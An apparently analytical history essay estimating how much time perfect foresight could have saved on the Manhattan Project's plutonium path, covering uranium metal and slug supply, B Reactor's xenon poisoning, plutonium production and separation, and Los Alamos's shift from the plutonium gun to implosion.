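Ore was not a constraint. Smyth reports that a November 1942 survey found adequate tonnages available for immediate delivery. *Manhattan Project feed materials program* gives the project's goal that year as about 1,700 tons of black oxide, the form in which it bought much of its uranium. That much oxide contains over 1,400 tons of uranium, enough to load one Hanford reactor at least five times. By the end of 1946 the project had acquired about 10,000 tons of oxide, more than two-thirds of it from the Belgian Congo.

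Purity was harder to achieve, because small amounts of some impurities absorb enough neutrons to stop a chain reaction. With the commercial oxide available at the end of 1941, k was about 0.87. Cleaner oxide arrived in the spring of 1942 and raised it to 0.98. In July, with oxide that a St. Louis chemical company had purified by a new method, Fermi's group measured a k of 1.007, the first result above 1.

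The St. Louis refinery best shows how quickly a known process could go into production. The company agreed to do the work in early May 1942 and was delivering 30 tons a month in July.

Working out how to turn the oxide into metal took longer. Westinghouse had a process, but it needed a salt that the company made using sunlight, which limited production. Once chemists found a substitute salt, two other companies began making the metal in bulk, and its price fell from about $1,000 a pound to $22. Meanwhile, a group at Iowa State College developed a simpler and cheaper method and had made more than a ton of metal by the end of November. By mid-1943, the group and the other producers were all using the final version of this method.

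The table shows how supply grew. The figures up to January 1943 come from Smyth and the later ones from DuPont. The September and January totals are estimates based on the weight of the rods.

| Date | Level reached |
|---|---|
| End of 1941 | A few grams of good uranium metal and a few pounds of impure powder |
| May 1942 | 15 tons a month of cleaner black oxide |
| July 1942 | 30 tons a month of purified oxide |
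| October 1942 | 1,000 pounds a day of the salt for making metal |
| November 1942 | About 6 tons of metal in the first reactor |
| January 1943 | About 10 tons of metal a month expected from two suppliers |
| Late August 1943 | 253 tons of billets pressed into rods since March |
| Late September 1943 | About 370 tons |
| Late January 1944 | About 690 tons |
| 20 August 1944 | About 1,515 tons |

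The later totals count some uranium twice because suppliers recast scrap into new billets. Even so, the presses handled about 105 tons a month in the year from August 1943, ten times the output expected that January.

Smyth says the shortage of uranium metal seriously delayed progress in 1942. For nearly nine months the physicists didn't have the materials for a reactor, so they ran small experiments to refine their calculations. A planner who already knew the results could have skipped the experiments, but would still have had to wait for the materials.

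Most of that delay came before Groves took charge, so it affects only the variant clock that starts in January 1942. On the main clock, the refinery is already running and the Iowa chemists are making metal when the planner begins. The planner could tell every supplier to adopt the Iowa method at once, instead of letting them converge on it over the next nine months. But they would still need to build the furnaces, and the refinery would have to grow. Thirty tons of purified oxide contain about 26 tons of uranium, and at that rate it would take more than a year to supply 430 tons of billets, even with some recasting.

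### Graphite and aluminium tubes

Foresight would have saved almost no time on graphite. American companies already made it in very large quantities, and the project had to persuade them to make it purer and to put its orders ahead of others. Experts at the National Bureau of Standards suggested changes, and two manufacturers produced graphite that absorbed about 20 per cent fewer neutrons than the usual commercial material. Smyth considers the purity problem essentially solved by mid-1942, when the project placed large orders with the help of the War Production Board.

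That was nearly two years before crews began stacking B Reactor's graphite in May 1944. On the quickest schedule in the previous section, they would have started in late September 1943, which would still have given the manufacturers more than a year to make 1,200 tons.

The tubes were a less familiar product. They had to carry water through the reactor without leaking, corroding or absorbing too many neutrons. In early 1943, aluminium was the only available metal that the designers thought might work, and Smyth says doubts about corrosion lasted until the plant had been running for some time. Foresight would have removed those doubts, but it would not have changed the choice of metal.

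Making the tubes depended partly on having the authority to interrupt bomber production. Each tube was about 50 feet long, and Bankoff recalls that only one machine in the world could draw tubes of that length. It belonged to the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), which was using it to make wing spars for bombers (he says B-59s, presumably meaning B-29s). Three academics from Chicago had to convince Alcoa's managers that they understood the problem and had a government directive to stop wing spar production. After some quick experiments, tube production went reasonably smoothly.

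A planner could have made the same request in October 1942. On the quickest schedule, crews would have been ready to install the tubes about a year later, so the machine would have had to make six or seven per working day. That was probably manageable, but it would have meant building fewer bombers.

### Pressing the rods

In early 1943 nobody had fabricated uranium in bulk. In February DuPont began looking for a company with a suitable press. The one it found, in Columbus, Ohio, pressed its first billets on 31 March. A second company, Revere Copper and Brass in Detroit, began in July and made all the Hanford rods.

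Revere's presses had spare capacity. Security rules limited the company to pressing uranium at weekends, yet it still processed more than 1,200 tons in a year. If the billets had arrived sooner, Revere could presumably have pressed them sooner, although the Army would have had to find a way to keep weekday pressing secret.

Not knowing how uranium behaved caused plenty of trouble. At first the Metallurgical Laboratory told companies to store it in separate stacks of no more than five tons, in case a chain reaction started. This was a real nuisance, and when DuPont asked for a test, the laboratory found no danger. Uranium shavings caught fire on their own, and small amounts of water made the fires worse. It took until the end of August 1943 to find a reasonably reliable way of controlling these fires.

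DuPont also changed the diameter of the Hanford rods twice. The second change left it with 6,231 rods that were thicker than necessary. It tried hammering some down to size, which damaged the metal. It also looked into drawing them through a die and passing them between rollers, but adopted neither method. A planner would have avoided all of this but saved little time, because Revere kept pressing rods while the experiments went on elsewhere.

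The more serious problem began around the turn of 1944, when DuPont found cracks and holes inside the rods. Engineers spent months comparing the failures with the composition of the billets, and traced many of the failures to iron. By mid-March the Army had found that more than three-quarters of the billets with too much iron failed in the press. With foresight, the suppliers would have known this before they cast the first billet. But knowing the cause wasn't always enough to prevent the problem, since iron-rich billets turned up again in shipments to Revere for several weeks after the engineers had identified it.

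None of this held up the first reactor load. If we take the yield of 62.5 per cent and assume a steady rate between the dates DuPont gives, Revere had pressed enough metal for 50,000 Hanford slugs by about 12 December 1943, nine months before Fermi loaded the first one. The metal could not be used until someone worked out how to seal it.

### Sealing the slugs

Uranium reacts with water, so a bare slug would have released dangerous amounts of radioactive material into the cooling water and would probably have disintegrated. Each slug therefore needed an aluminium can with a watertight weld. At Hanford, DuPont also wanted a layer of metal bonding the slug to its can, so that heat could pass easily into the water. Smyth calls canning one of the most difficult problems of these reactors.

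The slugs for Oak Ridge were easier to make because that reactor was air-cooled and DuPont could leave out the bond. Alcoa was supposed to deliver 56,000 of them by 30 June 1943 but didn't get properly started until 14 June. It averaged about 865 a day in its first month and 1,260 a day in August. At those rates it would have reached 56,000 in early September, two months late but two months before the pilot reactor started up.

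Many of the slugs then proved to be bad. Alcoa had believed that about 97 per cent of its welds were tight, and its test results had supported this, but a more severe test found that about half of them leaked. By then the company had stopped trying to improve the weld, because everyone thought the problem was under control. DuPont put much of the blame on the lack of a clear specification of what a slug had to withstand. A planner with perfect foresight would have known which test to use before Alcoa sealed the first slug.

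DuPont originally planned to use almost the same welding method for Hanford. On 1 November 1943 it chose its first design for a bonded slug, which had a double can, but it dropped that design on 8 January 1944. The replacement had a single can and a different bonding metal. Results in February were encouraging, but by mid-April fewer than 20 per cent of the new slugs were acceptable.

On 2 May the outlook was so discouraging that DuPont ordered 48,000 unbonded slugs from outside companies. Unbonded slugs were a known product, and about 85 per cent of recent ones for Oak Ridge had passed inspection. They were less suitable for Hanford, but B Reactor could run on them if the bonded slugs weren't ready.

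By late July, Hanford had overcome the main difficulties and was producing more and more good slugs, so DuPont no longer needed the backup order and stopped it after about 37,000. Fermi began loading the reactor about seven weeks later. To make all 50,000 slugs in those seven weeks, Hanford would have had to seal about 1,000 a day, close to the best rate Alcoa had managed with the smaller Oak Ridge slugs.

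It took almost nine months to get from the first design to a process that worked, and foresight would probably have saved most of that time. DuPont wrote that, as of late April, better operating technique alone could not be expected to improve the slugs substantially. This suggests that the workers were doing roughly what the process required and that the process itself was wrong.

The inspection standards rested almost entirely on theory and calculation, and DuPont admitted that they "might be significantly in error". Inspectors may have rejected some usable slugs, which a planner with perfect foresight could have identified and loaded.

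Some of the work would have remained even with perfect foresight. Nobody had made cans commercially to such fine tolerances, and one supplier's first cans were out of round, with gouges in the bottoms. Workers also needed practice. In February 1944 Alcoa was welding slugs on a production scale, but only about 65 per cent were acceptable, even with supervisors from DuPont and the Metallurgical Laboratory.

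DuPont also avoided some delays by ordering tooling for every cap design under consideration. It expected to throw most of the tooling away, but it could start making the chosen design at once. A planner with perfect foresight would have ordered a single set, which would have saved money but little time.

### The earliest full load

When could a full load of fuel be ready if the planner orders the right processes in October 1942, from the Iowa method for making metal to the final method of sealing slugs?

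The answer depends mostly on how quickly the furnaces can increase their output. In the fast case, suppliers produce 10 tons of billets in January 1943, as expected at the time, and monthly output then rises by 20 tons each month until June, when it levels off at 110 tons. In the slow case, billets arrive as they did historically.

In both cases Oak Ridge and the Chicago experiments keep the 253 tons of billets that they actually received. The fast case therefore needs about 570 tons in total before there is enough metal for 50,000 Hanford slugs:

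10 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 90 + 110 = 360 tons by the end of June

360 + 110 = 470 tons by the end of July

Output passes 570 tons in the last days of August.

The fast case allows 30 days to turn the last billets into finished slugs, and the slow case allows 75, which is the time between the first rods in March 1943 and the start of regular sealing at Alcoa.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Billets for 50,000 slugs | 29 August 1943 | 12 December 1943 |
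| Billets for 67,000 slugs | 28 September 1943 | 17 January 1944 |
| 50,000 finished slugs | 28 September 1943 (Day 370) | 25 February 1944 (Day 520) |
| 67,000 finished slugs | 28 October 1943 (Day 400) | 1 April 1944 (Day 556) |

Sealing would not slow this down if the process worked. At 110 tons of billets a month, Hanford would have to seal about 660 slugs per working day, roughly half Alcoa's best rate.

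The fast case, in which suppliers reach roughly the historical level of 1943–44 about two months early, is optimistic but not absurd. The St. Louis refinery had gone from an agreement to 30 tons a month in about two months, so expanding the supply of oxide by the spring of 1943 seems feasible. Getting the metal furnaces to 110 tons a month is more doubtful, because the Iowa group had made little more than a ton by the end of November 1942.

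On these dates, a full load of fuel would be ready five to ten and a half months before B Reactor was first loaded. Whether that shortens the project depends on when the reactor is ready for fuel, which with finished blueprints could be between Day 478 and Day 590. In the fast case, the fuel is ready at least 78 days before the reactor. In the slow case, the fuel is ready 34 days before a Day 590 reactor, but a Day 478 reactor would have to wait 78 days for a full load.

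The planner could close that gap by taking metal from Oak Ridge. If all 253 tons had gone into Hanford slugs, the slow case would have had enough billets for a full load by about 22 October 1943, nearly three months sooner. That would leave the pilot reactor without fuel and Hanford's operators with nowhere to train. But the pilot didn't need all its slugs to start up, so the planner could give it a smaller load and send the rest of the metal to Hanford.

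## From reactor start-up to separated plutonium

Even with good fuel, a reactor has to run for weeks before anyone can take useful plutonium out of it. B Reactor started on 26 September 1944, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium 129 days later. The first slugs went through the following stages in that time.

| Where the first slugs were | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| In B Reactor | 26 September to 28 November 1944 | 63 |
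| Cooling under water | 28 November to 26 December 1944 | 28 |
| In T Plant and on the way to Los Alamos | 26 December 1944 to 2 February 1945 | 38 |

Sources disagree about when the first slugs left the reactor. The Atomic Archive gives Christmas Day, but T Plant began dissolving slugs the next day, which would have left no time for cooling. The Manhattan District gives 28 November, which fits the rest of the record.

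The operators produced this first batch well ahead of DuPont's plan by processing slugs that contained very little plutonium. The first discharge of 8.3 tons of uranium held about 196 grams of plutonium by the Manhattan District's calculation, or about 3 per cent of the 6.2 kilograms used in one bomb.

The date when the separation plant could have produced 6.2 kilograms of plutonium is therefore a better guide to when a planner could have had a bomb than the date of the first delivery.

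### The xenon shutdown

Operators loaded B Reactor gradually and measured as they went. With no water in the tubes, a chain reaction began when they had filled 400 of the 2,004. Water absorbs neutrons, so with the cooling water running they needed about 834. They had 901 tubes loaded when they started the reactor at very low power at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September. (The American Physical Society says 1,500, but the Manhattan District follows the loading almost hour by hour and is probably right.)

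At 1:40 the next morning they raised the power to 9 megawatts. About an hour later they noticed it falling, and by 6:30 that evening the chain reaction had stopped. The following morning it started again, though no one had fixed anything. When they raised the power, it stopped again.

They first suspected a water leak or something in the water, and found no sign of either. Crawford Greenewalt, who headed DuPont's technical work on plutonium, plotted the readings that night and got a straight line, which told him that he was looking at radioactive decay. He left his notes at the reactor at two or three in the morning and went to bed. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* he recalls that his colleagues had solved the problem by the time he got up. (He also recalls using log-log paper. Decay gives a straight line on semi-log paper, so he may have misremembered the paper.)

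John Wheeler, a physicist working for DuPont, proposed that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon, which was absorbing neutrons. Fermi's calculations supported this. Uranium fission sometimes produces tellurium-135, which becomes iodine-135 within minutes. Half the iodine turns into xenon-135 in a little under seven hours, and half the xenon turns into harmless caesium in a little over nine. According to the Manhattan District, xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as any element previously known.

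These half-lives explain what the operators saw. The reactor ran normally at first because there was no xenon yet. As iodine decayed, xenon accumulated until it absorbed too many neutrons for the reaction to continue. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed, and after some hours the reaction could start again.

They also explain why adding fuel could solve the problem. Xenon disappears in two ways, because it decays and because a xenon atom that absorbs a neutron turns into a form that absorbs hardly any more. At a steady power the amount settles at:

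xenon present = xenon formed per hour ÷ (fraction that decays per hour + fraction that neutrons destroy per hour)

The rate at which xenon forms and the fraction of it that neutrons destroy each second both rise in proportion to power. At low power, decay removes most of the xenon, so doubling the power nearly doubles the amount present. At high power, neutrons remove most of it, so doubling the power roughly doubles both the rate of formation and the fraction removed each second, and the amount present hardly changes. The loss of neutrons to xenon therefore has a ceiling, and a reactor with enough spare fuel to cover that loss can run at any power its cooling can handle.

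The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* says that scientists got round the xenon by raising the power enough to overwhelm it. This is a little misleading, since more power alone is what had stopped the reactor. They needed more fuel first. The Manhattan District records what happened as they added it:

| Tubes loaded | Power reached (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1,003 | 17 |
| 1,128 | 30 |
| 1,300 | 60 |
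| 1,500 | 90 |
| 2,004 | 250 |

The physicists had predicted 14 megawatts for 1,000 tubes and 216 megawatts for all 2,004. They expected the last part of this power to come gradually, as neutrons destroyed neutron-absorbing impurities such as boron and as new plutonium began to fission too.

### Who added the spare tubes, and what they were worth

Wigner's group had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes. A colleague of Wigner's recalls, in the correspondence around Bankoff's letter, that they chose this number because uranium was short. In the spring of 1942 the head of the Chicago laboratory told the group to manage with 200 tons, enough to fill 1,500 tubes. More uranium was available by the time DuPont took over the design.

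Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the other 504. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and added a third to the capacity because chemical engineers normally did. Wigner's colleague had heard that Fermi suggested the addition and that George Graves, another DuPont engineer, made the decision. None of them knew about xenon, but the margin wasn't pure luck. According to the Manhattan District, people had recognised early on that a fission product might absorb a lot of neutrons.

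With only Wigner's 1,500 tubes, B Reactor still ran at 90 megawatts for most of November despite the xenon. Three reactors at that power would have made enough plutonium for a bomb about every 31 days. The spare tubes nearly tripled their output, which mattered a great deal in 1945, but the project would have had plutonium without them. Bankoff thinks that if the xenon had outpaced the added fuel all the way to full capacity, the reactor would have been useless and the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. That would be true of a stronger poison than xenon.

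The xenon would hardly have mattered to a planner with perfect foresight. It reaches its steady level in about two days, and any further delay came from not knowing about it. According to the Manhattan District, a stronger absorber would have shown up earlier in the experimental reactors, but xenon could have been detected there too. After the shutdown, Walter Zinn ran a small research reactor near Chicago at full power for twelve hours and found the same pattern, although a search at the Oak Ridge pilot reactor found nothing. If someone had done Zinn's test a month earlier, the operators could have started B Reactor with a plan for the xenon.

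### Why B Reactor took 131 days to reach full power

The next two reactors reached full power much sooner after starting, as the Manhattan District's dates show.

| Reactor | First fuel | Start-up | Full power | Days from start-up to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 September 1944 | 26 September 1944 | 4 February 1945 | 131 |
| D | 5 December 1944 | 17 December 1944 | 11 February 1945 | 56 |
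| F | 15 February 1945 | 25 February 1945 | 8 March 1945 | 11 |

B and D reached full power only a week apart, although B had started 82 days earlier, so both seem to have been held up by the same things. Although each reactor took less than half as long as the one before, as on a learning curve, there would be no reason for B and D to finish together if D had been faster only because its crew had learned from B how to raise the power.

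B Reactor's operators spent October increasing the number of loaded tubes from 901 to 1,500. They then held the reactor at 90 megawatts for most of November to collect reliable data for loading the remaining tubes and forecasting how much plutonium they would get. According to the American Physical Society, they also had to connect the extra tubes to the cooling system.

The operators also held back B's last 500 tubes until D Reactor was ready for a test. A fully loaded reactor with no xenon in it, as after a long shutdown, has far more spare neutrons than its designers had expected, and it is also more reactive when dry. Before filling B, the operators wanted to be sure that the safety rods could stop the reaction even if the water failed. They tested this by loading all 2,004 of D's tubes without water, and finished loading on 10 December. D was still being built for most of that autumn,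 so B stayed partly loaded.

Operators shut B down on 20 December to finish loading it, and had every tube full by the 28th. By then D had been running for eleven days and had reached about 180 megawatts. D took another six weeks to reach 250. Over almost the same period, B went from full loading to full power in 38 days.

It isn't entirely clear what held both reactors back in January. The Manhattan District says only that operators raised the power as fast as their knowledge of the process allowed. One likely cause is a film that built up on the cooling surfaces and made it harder to push water through the tubes. After four months, the film in B was thick enough to need removing. On 26 January operators scoured it off by adding a fine abrasive earth to the water, and B reached full power nine days later.

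F Reactor is therefore the only one of the three whose start-up time shows how fast a crew could go when it knew what to do. Its operators knew about the xenon, the safety rods and the film, and reached full power in 11 days. A planner could hope for something similar at B, though probably a little slower. F's crew could learn from colleagues who had already started two identical reactors, while B's crew, even with the same knowledge, would have practised only on the small reactor at Oak Ridge. A reasonable range for B is 11 days, as at F, to the 38 days it actually took once fully loaded with fuel.

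That would have brought B Reactor to full power 93 to 120 days sooner. It would have produced enough plutonium for a bomb sooner too, but by fewer days, because the reactor was already making plutonium before it reached full power.

### How fast the reactors made plutonium

At the rate used earlier, three-quarters of a gram per megawatt-day, one reactor at full power needs 33 days to make the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in one bomb, and three reactors need 11. The Manhattan District gives a higher yield, 0.91 gram ready for delivery per megawatt-day, which would shorten these times to 27 and 9 days. The estimates here use the lower yield.

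We can use the same rate to work out roughly when Hanford first had 6.2 kilograms of plutonium inside its slugs. B ran at about 90 megawatts through November and at that level or higher until 20 December, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. By the end of December B was at about 150 megawatts and D at about 180, and together they were making nearly 250 grams a day. They would have passed 6.2 kilograms around 8 January 1945. (This leaves out the plutonium made in October and in D's first ten days, which would make the date earlier, and any stoppages, which would make it later.)

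Hanford had enough plutonium for a bomb more than six months before the Trinity test, but it was scattered through about 500 tons of intensely radioactive uranium.

If B's power had risen steadily to its full level over 11 to 38 days, B alone would have made 6.2 kilograms by some date between 4 and 17 November, seven to nine weeks earlier than the two reactors did together. This gap is a fairer measure of the delay caused by xenon and the other start-up troubles than the 120 days by which B trailed F's pace.

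### How long to leave the slugs in

If the planner empties the reactor as soon as it contains 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, 33 days after it reaches full power, the separation plant has to process the whole load, about 250 tons with every tube full. Leaving the slugs in longer puts more plutonium in each ton, so the plant has less to process to get the same amount of plutonium.

With 250 tons in the reactor and 250 megawatts of power, an average ton gains 0.75 gram of plutonium a day.

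| Days at full power | Plutonium per ton of uranium | Uranium to process for 6.2 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 25 grams | 250 tons |
| 60 | 45 grams | 138 tons |
| 100 | 75 grams | 83 tons |

The first batch from B Reactor contained about 24 grams of plutonium per ton, close to the top row. T Plant normally took about one ton at a time, so at that concentration it would have had to run the whole process more than 250 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb.

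The supply of fresh fuel was also a constraint. At the rate the presses worked in the year from August 1943, replacing 250 tons of slugs would have taken almost four months, so an operator who emptied the reactor every 33 days would soon have run out of fuel.

These limits explain why slugs normally stayed in the reactor much longer than 33 days. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gives an average of 100 days. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* says workers pushed out 10 to 20 per cent of the slugs every four to six weeks, which would mean an average stay of at least 140 days, though that may describe a less hurried period than the spring of 1945. The stay also had an upper limit, because plutonium left too long in a reactor picks up an isotope that bomb designers don't want.

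The reactor's power set the rate at which it made plutonium, and no planner could change that. Planners could choose how long to leave the slugs in, and the best choice depended on the project's goal. In July 1944 Hanford's staff had nearly finished studying an emergency plan to produce two kilograms as early as possible. By August, according to the Manhattan District, they had dropped it and returned to the plan of making as much as they could over a longer period. A planner who knew exactly how much plutonium one bomb needed would have reconsidered that decision.

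### How long to let them cool

The slugs had to cool for two reasons. The first is that some of the plutonium has not yet formed when the slugs leave the reactor. Uranium that has absorbed a neutron first becomes neptunium, which decays into plutonium with a half-life of two and a third days. If the slugs were processed at once, the remaining neptunium would be lost with the waste. After two weeks less than 2 per cent of it is left, so this reason alone would justify a cooling period of about that length.

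The other reason to let the slugs cool was safety. Dissolving them released radioactive gases, including iodine, and the longer they had cooled, the less there was to release. The Manhattan District estimated that operators had to dilute each cubic foot of gas with a cubic mile of air. Operators sent the gas up tall stacks and used weather forecasts to choose when to start dissolving, because the hills around Hanford could trap the air.

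The most troublesome form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Cooling the slugs for 30 days instead of 60 therefore leaves about 13 times as much of this iodine in them, and cooling them for only 15 days leaves about 50 times as much.

The original plan was 60 days. The first batch got 28, which was less risky than it sounds because those slugs had spent so little time at power. Operators then settled on about 35 days. Later in 1945 they went back to 60, so that was apparently what they considered right when they had the time. (The National Park Service gives two to three months, which is longer than the wartime practice.)

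Perfect foresight would not have changed the decay rates. The planner might have known exactly how much harm each shorter cooling period would do, but somebody would still have had to decide whether to accept that harm.

### The first batch

T Plant took 38 days to process the first slugs and get their plutonium to Los Alamos, which seems slow for 8.3 tons of slugs. At one ton a day, the crew could have started processing the last of them by the second week.

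Separation was slow partly because nobody had done it on anything like the same scale. The crew could never touch the equipment again once it had run, and they had to reduce the product's radioactivity to one ten-millionth of its starting value. According to the Manhattan District, they had prepared by flushing the equipment with water, then running the chemicals through it without uranium, then with ordinary uranium, and then with traces of radioactive material added. They also tested it with irradiated slugs from Oak Ridge.

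Those tests turned up at least one fault that foreknowledge would have prevented. The plastic gaskets that sealed the pipe joints deformed when the crew tightened them, and engineers replaced them with asbestos gaskets, which Oak Ridge was already using.

By the end of January 1945 the crew had the entire process working. A planner with foresight could have given them the right gaskets and settings from the start, but they would still have needed the rehearsals, because nobody could enter the plant after the first day. If later batches took about ten days, which seems plausible from the length of the individual steps, foresight might have saved up to four weeks on the first batch.

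That saving would have applied to 196 grams of plutonium. It would have done more to help the Los Alamos chemists, who had hardly any plutonium to work with, than to bring forward the date of the first bomb.

### The speed-up of 1945

All three reactors ran at full power together for the first time on 28 March 1945. In April, trains left for Los Alamos every five days with kilogram-scale shipments of plutonium. If each shipment was about one kilogram, Hanford was delivering about 200 grams a day, while its reactors were making about 560.

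Most of that gap was the delay between making plutonium and separating it. The slugs that T Plant processed in April had left the reactors at least a month earlier, when F Reactor had barely started. The second separation plant also did not open until 13 April.

At that rate, Los Alamos would have received its first 6.2 kilograms around the beginning of May, about 217 days after B Reactor started. This figure is rough because "in the kilogram range" could mean rather more or less than one kilogram.

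Los Alamos still needed plutonium for the Trinity test and then for a bomb to use on Japan, so Hanford was under intense pressure in June and early July. Operators cut the cooling period to less than 30 days, perhaps to as little as 15, and experimented with larger batches in the separation plants.

The larger batches brought a different danger, because enough plutonium dissolved in one tank can start a chain reaction, and nobody knew at the time how much was safe. Such an accident could have killed the people nearby and closed the plant. Hanford changed its procedures in July and August to reduce the risk, and the Manhattan District lists working out the safe limit among the developments of 1945.

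Foresight would have helped far more with batch size than with cooling time. A planner who knew the largest safe batch size could have used it from the first day. Shorter cooling put more radioactive iodine into the air, and foresight could not have changed that.

### From start-up to enough for a bomb

How soon after start-up could a planner with foresight have had 6.2 kilograms of separated plutonium, using B Reactor alone?

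Suppose the reactor reaches full power in 11 days, as F did, and operators remove the first slugs 33 days later. The slugs cool for 28 days, as the historical first batch did. T Plant then processes a ton a day, and operators keep sending it slugs that have been in the reactor a little longer. The rate of a ton a day is a guess, but by late 1946 the plants were taking a ton and a half at a time and the slowest step took about 16 hours.

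The first ton yields 25 grams, and each one after that yields 0.75 gram more than the last. It takes 100 tons, and so 100 days, to reach 6.2 kilograms:

11 + 33 + 28 + 100 = 172 days

If a second separation plant is working from the beginning, the last part falls to 64 days and the total to 136. The final batch would need about ten more days to get through the plant, which brings the total to about 180 days with one separation plant and 145 with two. Taking 38 days instead of 11 to reach full power would add about two weeks.

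This stage seems to have taken 217 days. Foresight would have shortened it by roughly five weeks with one plant and ten with two, but the planner would have needed T Plant 72 days after start-up instead of 91.

Operators could probably do slightly better by taking slugs from the middle of the reactor first, where plutonium builds up fastest. More reactors would not help much, because one reactor at full power already makes plutonium faster than a single plant can separate it at these concentrations. The Manhattan Project started D and F Reactors before it opened its second separation plant, but a planner in a hurry for one bomb would have opened the plant first.

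## Bomb design and the Trinity test

Even if Hanford had delivered plutonium months sooner, Los Alamos would have had to finish the bomb sooner to make use of it, because in 1945 the two were ready at almost the same time. According to the Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, Los Alamos had received enough plutonium by about 29 June, 17 days before the Trinity test. By the estimate above, enough had arrived by early May, so either the April shipments were smaller than assumed or the laboratory had used some of the plutonium in experiments.

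### Why Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and at first concentrated on gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass big enough for a chain reaction. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) says that the gun design looked simpler and far more certain than the alternatives.

The gun would not work with plutonium because some of the plutonium absorbs another neutron in the reactor and becomes plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. A gun brings its two pieces together slowly enough for one of these neutrons to start the chain reaction too early, and the pieces would then melt before they met.

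Seaborg had warned about this isotope, but the laboratory needed plutonium from a reactor to find out how bad the problem was. The physicist Emilio Segrè began to get worrying results in the spring of 1944 and confirmed them in July. The project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to the Department of Energy's *implosion necessity*. The Atomic Archive's *Hanford's Role* notes that B Reactor was almost complete by then.

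The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives surround the plutonium and squeeze it very quickly. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of weapon engineering, had given implosion a low priority because the gun seemed practical. The mathematician John von Neumann revived interest in implosion in late 1943, but it still seemed unlikely to work in the summer of 1944.

A planner with foresight would never have started on the plutonium gun. The laboratory treated implosion as its second choice for about 470 days, from April 1943 to July 1944. It didn't waste all of that time, since it was also hiring people, building workshops and developing the uranium gun. But the plutonium gun also required extremely pure plutonium, and the chemists spent much of their effort on purification. Implosion didn't require plutonium that pure.

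### How much of the last year was search

Los Alamos took 364 days to get from dropping the plutonium gun to testing an implosion bomb.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1944 | The project drops the plutonium gun | 663 |
| 14 August 1944 | Two new divisions begin work on implosion | 691 |
| End of February 1945 | Los Alamos freezes the implosion design | 889 |
| Start of May 1945 | The explosives division has almost stopped doing research | 951 |
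| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test | 1,027 |

Researchers spent most of the 226 days before the freeze searching for a workable design. *Exploring the Plutonium Implosion Weapon* (2010), a chapter in a technical history of Los Alamos, describes seven experimental programmes running side by side. The theory was incomplete, so researchers relied mainly on informed trial and error, and many of their efforts overlapped. A planner who already knew the design could have skipped most of this work, though some experiments would still have been useful for checking finished parts.

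*Building the Implosion Gadget* (2010), another chapter of the same history, records that George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, reported in April that the major gambles involved in the freeze had paid off. So for some weeks after the end of February, the laboratory was still finding out whether the frozen design would work. By May he thought his division's work was so largely production, inspection and testing that research summaries seemed pointless, and he stopped writing them. Most of the crucial components still gave trouble almost until the test.

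Other accounts date the freeze later. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* dates the approval of the implosion design to March. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, part of the official wartime history of Los Alamos, puts the final freeze in April, when the laboratory gave up its alternative designs. These dates probably mark stages of the same decision.

The search took 62 per cent of the 364 days if it ended with the freeze in February, or 79 per cent if it went on until May. That leaves between 76 and 138 days for making, inspecting and testing. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the laboratory had begun arranging to buy some components in the autumn of 1944, while it was still searching.

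Slow production also delayed the test. Oppenheimer's laboratory had accepted 4 July as the target date, but according to the Atomic Archive's *Trial Run*, late deliveries of the moulds for the explosive parts and a tight supply of plutonium made that impossible. On 9 June the committee in charge of the implosion schedule decided that 13 July was the earliest possible date and 23 July the probable one. Ten days later, Oppenheimer told his group leaders that none of them had believed 4 July was realistic.

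Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, writes in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* that on 30 June every division leader gave the earliest date by which his work could be ready. The test was moved to 16 July to fit those dates. Groves refused to delay it further because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a bomb.

### When could a bomb have been waiting?

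In early 1943, Los Alamos could not have done the work it did in the 138 days after the 1945 freeze. Counting 138 days from the laboratory's opening gives a bomb that was ready except for its plutonium in August 1943, which is much too optimistic.

The chemistry and metallurgy division had about 20 people in June 1943 and about 400 at its peak in 1945. Its main building was not largely finished until December 1943. The laboratory never had enough housing, and it offered machinists a bonus to come without their families.

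Some of the help that arrived in late 1944 would not have been available a year earlier. James Conant sent Los Alamos every scientist Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, but in 1943 those scientists were still busy with reactors and uranium. A rocket group at the California Institute of Technology took over some of the component work because it had nearly finished its own research.

Suppliers were also slow. In the spring of 1945, manufacturers quoted six to fifteen weeks for equipment that the Trinity team wanted in three. Fifteen weeks was most of the time between the freeze and the test. A planner with a finished list of parts could have ordered the slowest items first, but could not have made the factories less busy.

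The table gives three rougher but safer estimates of when a bomb could have been complete except for its plutonium.

| Work begins | Time allowed | Bomb ready for plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943, when the laboratory opens | 364 days, as long as the real effort including the search | 30 March 1944 (Day 554) |
| December 1943, with the chemistry building in use | 138 days, as after the freeze | 17 April 1944 (Day 572) |
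| December 1943 | 276 days, twice as long to allow for a smaller laboratory | 2 September 1944 (Day 710) |

On the quickest assumptions in the earlier sections, Hanford could have separated enough plutonium by about Day 636, in June 1944. The bomb design would then have been ready 64 to 82 days before the plutonium on the first two estimates, but 74 days after it on the third. On the slow blueprint schedule, with one separation plant, the plutonium would have been ready at about Day 783, more than two months after the bomb design even on the third estimate.

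So bomb design would probably have had float if the planner had prioritized implosion from 1943. If it had still been the bottleneck, the planner could have relieved it more easily than one at Hanford. Developing and producing the weapons took less than a tenth of the project's money, and a few hundred extra machinists and technicians are easier to find than 6,000 construction workers.

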